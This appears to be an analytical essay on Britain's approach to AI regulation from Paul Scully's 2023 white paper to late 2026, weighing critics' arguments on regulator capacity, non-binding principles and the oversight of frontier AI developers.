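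In his reply, Scully urged Jones to "exercise caution" about claiming that ministers saw no need for a new law. He said the government was building on existing regulation "at the moment" and would use sandboxes to work out solutions with scientists and the industry. It had to move "at pace", he said, since people had first heard of ChatGPT only a few months earlier (full speech at Parallel Parliament). He didn't say what sort of law he had in mind. The only law ministers expected to introduce was the duty on regulators, which would have done little for Jones because it would not have required anything of the companies building AI.

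Scully made a similar argument on the UKTN podcast. According to the programme's summary, he explained how existing regulators would create a "baseline" while the government learned more about AI risks. The word suggests that he saw this arrangement as a first stage.

Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, came closer to giving a test on 14 November 2023, the day after Scully left office. He told the Lords that the government might legislate once it had "evidence of substantial risks" that measures without legal force could not deal with, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. This rule is reasonable for harms that build up gradually, such as biased lending, because regulators can learn from early cases, but it is a poor one for a catastrophe, where the first clear evidence might come too late.

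In Parliament on 22 May and 29 June, Scully called the policy "proportionate" and "adaptable", but others often called it "light touch". Lawyers at Freshfields described it as "nimble and light-touch" in *UK explains how it will regulate AI*, and Sanchez-Graells used the label critically in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*. Nadine Dorries had also used it as culture secretary, promising a "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking" framework in her foreword to the 2022 policy paper, three months before Scully became tech minister. The phrase "light touch" does not appear in the white paper.

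The label is fair if it means only that the plan put no new legal duties on AI companies. Existing law still applied, so a bank that discriminated against borrowers would break the law whether or not it had used AI.

Britain still had no general AI law in September 2026, but ministers had not ruled one out. A government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that by December the government was prioritising an international agreement on safeguards, with dedicated domestic legislation to follow.

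## Where critics disagreed, and what the record shows

Scully's main critics accepted that existing regulators would help oversee AI, but doubted that the regulators had the staff to do it or that companies would follow principles they were free to ignore. They also asked who would watch the few laboratories whose models others were building on.

### Could the regulators cope?

In May 2023 an MP asked how much of its budget each regulator spent on AI, how many of its staff worked wholly or partly on AI, and whether it planned to do more. Scully gave no figures in his answer of 17 May, published on Parallel Parliament. He said it was "not a straightforward exercise to identify distinct 'AI resource'", and that officials were still talking to regulators to understand "their relative levels of capability". He promised further details in the autumn, when the government would respond to the consultation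 on the white paper.

Scully had a point that staff working on AI are hard to count, since an ICO investigator might spend one month on a recruitment algorithm and the next on a stolen laptop. But rough numbers would have been enough, and his answer included the awkward admission that ministers were still finding out how much expertise regulators had, seven weeks after publishing a plan that relied on it.

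Scully relied on the central team in Whitehall as a safeguard, saying it would quickly notice if a regulator was struggling and find it help from elsewhere in government. Labour's Lucy Powell complained on 6 June that ministers had given functions to "a whole plethora of regulators" when they should have coordinated the work centrally and shown more leadership, LBC reported. Her criticism was a little unfair, since coordination was one of the team's jobs, but the team could only advise.

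In February 2024, after Scully had left office, the government announced £10 million to help regulators build their knowledge of AI and develop tools for overseeing it. It also asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. The £10 million was a tenth of what ministers had already set aside for the Frontier AI Taskforce, which studied the most advanced models. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient.

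*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is the fullest test of the arrangement so far. The committee of MPs and peers took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings before reporting on 14 September. It found the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators dealt with some of the harms, but no single body coordinated them, and the gaps between them could leave people without redress. Its examples included software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and software that picked out workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee wanted an AI bill and a new regulator.

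Ministers intended the plan to fix the confusion and gaps that Scully had described, but according to the committee's evidence, it hasn't. The committee was looking at human rights, though, so its findings are of little use in judging how the FCA has handled lending or the MHRA medical devices. Testimony is also better evidence of what kinds of harm occur than of how common they are. The committee doesn't blame a shortage of staff in its summary, and more staff wouldn't allow a regulator to help someone whose complaint lies outside its powers.

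It is fair to hold Scully responsible for defending a plan without knowing whether the regulators could carry it out, but not for the size of the 2024 fund or Labour's two years in office before the committee reported. The figures that the MP requested in 2023 would do much to settle the question if regulators published them every year, along with the number of complaints about AI they had turned away and whether they had lacked the time or the power to act. The reasons would show whether regulators mostly needed more money or a new law.

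### Were principles without legal force enough?

Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the science committee, told the Commons on 29 June 2023 that she had at first thought it reasonable to extend Britain's existing laws. Hearing evidence on the committee changed her mind, according to the transcript on the Streetguide website. She now wanted "new, legally binding regulations" and a digital bill of rights that would outlaw the most dangerous uses of AI. She said ministers were letting the technology "off the leash" instead of reining it in.

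One of Butler's examples was body mass index, which a nineteenth-century astronomer and mathematician devised to describe the average man. Doctors now use it to help decide who may have certain operations. Butler argued that if medical software learns from records that rely on the measure, it will reproduce its flaws, and in ten or twenty years it will be too late to explain that the measure was always unfair to women, Asian men and black people. Such harm is easy to miss because no single patient can see it.

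Scully also faced criticism from a fellow Conservative, Jo Gideon, who pointed out that the white paper placed no new obligations on public bodies to be open about their use of AI. She described how the Dutch tax authorities had used an AI tool to look for childcare benefit fraud. The tool's mistakes ruined innocent families, and when they challenged the decisions, officials could not access the inputs to explain them. Contestability was one of the white paper's five principles, but it would have been little help to those families unless they could enforce it.

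Alex Davies-Jones, closing for Labour, said that the government's "test and learn" approach meant "hurt first, fix later" and that the white paper was already out of date. Powell had called it a "damp squib" three weeks earlier.

Other Conservatives defended the plan. Matt Warman thought AI needed principles but few new laws. He thought Parliament could close any real loophole that technology opened, as it had when it made upskirting a crime. Robin Millar warned against banning a technology because of its worst use. He said the EU's proposed ban on AI that recognises emotions might also prevent new therapies and teaching tools.

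Scully said of Butler's charge, "I do not think that is right", and argued that the white paper's flexibility kept it up to date. He also said industry supported the plans. The government had talked to more than 130 organisations the year before, and "developers, business users and funders" had praised the approach.

Flexibility is a decent answer to Davies-Jones, because a principle such as fairness will still make sense when the technology has changed. It doesn't answer Butler, who complained that nobody had to obey the principles. A rule can be both flexible and binding. For example, British employers have had a general legal duty to protect their workers' safety since 1974, and it still applies when they bring in machines invented later.

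Industry support is even weaker evidence. Scully named the groups that would bear the cost of binding rules, but no patients or workers. The talks took place in 2022, so most probably came before ChatGPT's release.

The statutory duty was the government's partial answer to Butler, though it would have bound regulators and not companies. In August 2023 the science committee urged ministers to introduce a narrow AI bill in the next session of Parliament. The King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the government's programme, did not include one.

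The consultation response was also late. Scully had promised it for the autumn. On 13 November, the day he lost his job, he was still saying, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that it would come "later this year" so that ministers could take account of the Bletchley summit. The government published it on 6 February 2024. Many of the people consulted had favoured a duty, but ministers decided not to rush into legislation. They said a voluntary approach was more adaptable and that they would keep the idea under review. No government has introduced the duty since.

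Scully spoke of the duty without qualification in July 2023, so he shares the blame for raising expectations of it. Donelan shelved the duty after Scully left, and Labour has not revived it.

Ministers have since followed something like Warman's advice. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister, Narayan (2026) said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Ministers evidently didn't think that principles alone could deal with this. A targeted ban works well when nobody defends a use of AI, but is much less useful against the slow, hidden unfairness that worried Butler, because somebody has to find the problem first.

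To decide between Butler and Scully, one would need to know how often a regulator told a company that its AI was unfair or too opaque, the company refused to change it, and no existing law let the regulator force the change. If this happened often, Butler was right. The Joint Committee's finding that people go without redress gives her some support, though some of those people may have had legal rights that they could not afford to enforce.

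### Who would oversee the developers?

Davies-Jones also asked Scully what assessment he had made of regulating foundation models straight away. He did not answer directly, but said that "no country can tackle AI on its own" and pointed to the coming summit, where governments would discuss the risks of frontier systems.

BBC News reported that Powell had already called for AI to be licensed in a similar way to medicines or nuclear power, and that Brad Smith of Microsoft had said the most powerful models might have to pass a safety review before deployment. Either scheme would require developers to satisfy an official body first, which was far more than the white paper asked. Nuclear plants need permission before they are built, so that comparison implies an earlier check than Smith's review, which would come once the model existed and could already be stolen or used internally by the company.

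The usual objection was that licences protect large firms. A big company, unlike a start-up, can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over millions of customers. When reporters raised this with Powell, she said she understood the concern about blocking "new players" and strengthening "big tech monopolies". She replied that Labour would guard against this and that clear rules would encourage small businesses to innovate, but LBC didn't report how. Smith's support for licensing should carry less weight because Microsoft could have afforded almost any review and had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

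Requiring a licence only for the most expensive models would avoid most of this problem, because a firm that can pay to train one can also pay for the tests. The problem would return as training became cheaper, because officials would then have to license smaller firms too or let some capable models go unchecked.

Another, more basic obstacle in 2023 was that nobody had an agreed test for whether a general-purpose model was safe, whereas a medicines regulator knows roughly what a trial should measure. The AI Safety Institute, which the government launched that November, was a sensible response. In his last answer on AI regulation, Scully said it would "carefully examine, test and evaluate new types of AI". The institute addressed part of the gap the white paper had left, though Scully, who was not the AI minister, can take little credit for it.

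The institute, now the AI Security Institute, has become good at testing AI models. Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October, in a statement titled *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that it had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute has since found that two OpenAI systems could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

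It still has no power over the companies it tests. In the same statement, Narayan said ministers had spent the previous few weeks working with the laboratories and the American government "to retain access" to models before release. Ministers would not have needed to do this if access had been secure.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee admired the institute but stressed that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that a company will tell it about an accident, or that anything will happen if it disagrees with a company about safety. The MPs listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment, and of any requirement to report serious incidents. They also wanted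 controls on what developers do with a model before release, which a review like Smith's would miss.

### The law after Scully

Ministers began to sound more willing to legislate within weeks of Scully's departure. In December 2023 Donelan told MPs that every nation would eventually have to pass laws on AI. The February 2024 response went further, making a case for binding requirements on the few companies building the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers would act only if voluntary measures proved inadequate and they understood the risks well enough to target the rules properly. They introduced no bill before losing the election that July.

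Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the same small group of companies, and the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim without naming a bill. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed legislation by at least a year because they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. That bill had not become law by November 2026, when the business committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

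Labour ministers have since left open whether to legislate. In a reply on 23 September 2026 to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Neither statement commits the government to a bill, and Conservative ministers could have made both in 2024.

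The nearest thing to a new law on frontier models is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. The government tabled the amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

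Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gave a much more alarming description of a new clause in the bill, apparently part of the same package. She wrote that ministers would be able to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. She opposes the clause, but her own account suggests a narrower reach, because a developer would come under the bill as a critical supplier, for instance when an energy company used its model. The clause would still give ministers a kind of legal power over developers that Scully's white paper never proposed. The bill was still before Parliament in late November, when MPs considered the Lords' changes, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

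As of early December 2026, a company may release a frontier model in Britain without a licence or an official safety test. General laws on data protection, discrimination and crime apply to it, as they did in 2023. The five principles still have no statutory backing. The government is working mainly abroad, where it hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree common safeguards, Business Quarter reported.

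Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended this position on the BBC on 6 December. He said that with a British law, the country might have "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, days after the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

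Scully had also said that no country could manage AI alone, but he used the point to promote a summit, while Reynolds uses it as a reason not to legislate at home. Reynolds's fear has some basis. Elle Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU has a general AI law and Britain doesn't, so the gap between them is a rough hint of how many releases such a law might delay or prevent. The gap is fairly small and may have other causes, and something other than an AI law must explain the British 7%.

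Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is true in law, but companies could decide that the British market isn't worth the trouble. Constantin, citing The Guardian, noted that officials also fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. If they are right, the voluntary system is weaker than it looks, because the companies could withdraw the same access for any other reason.

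Critics can ask Scully why his government left developers without an overseer in March 2023, when it knew about the gap. But the tests and specialists a regulator would have needed barely existed then. His successors have had both for some time, and they are responsible for the decision not to give the institute legal powers. If a laboratory refused to let the institute test a model, or released one despite the institute's warnings, that would be strong evidence for a law. It would support Reynolds if developers began to keep their best models out of places that require testing, and releases in the EU over the next few years should show whether they do.
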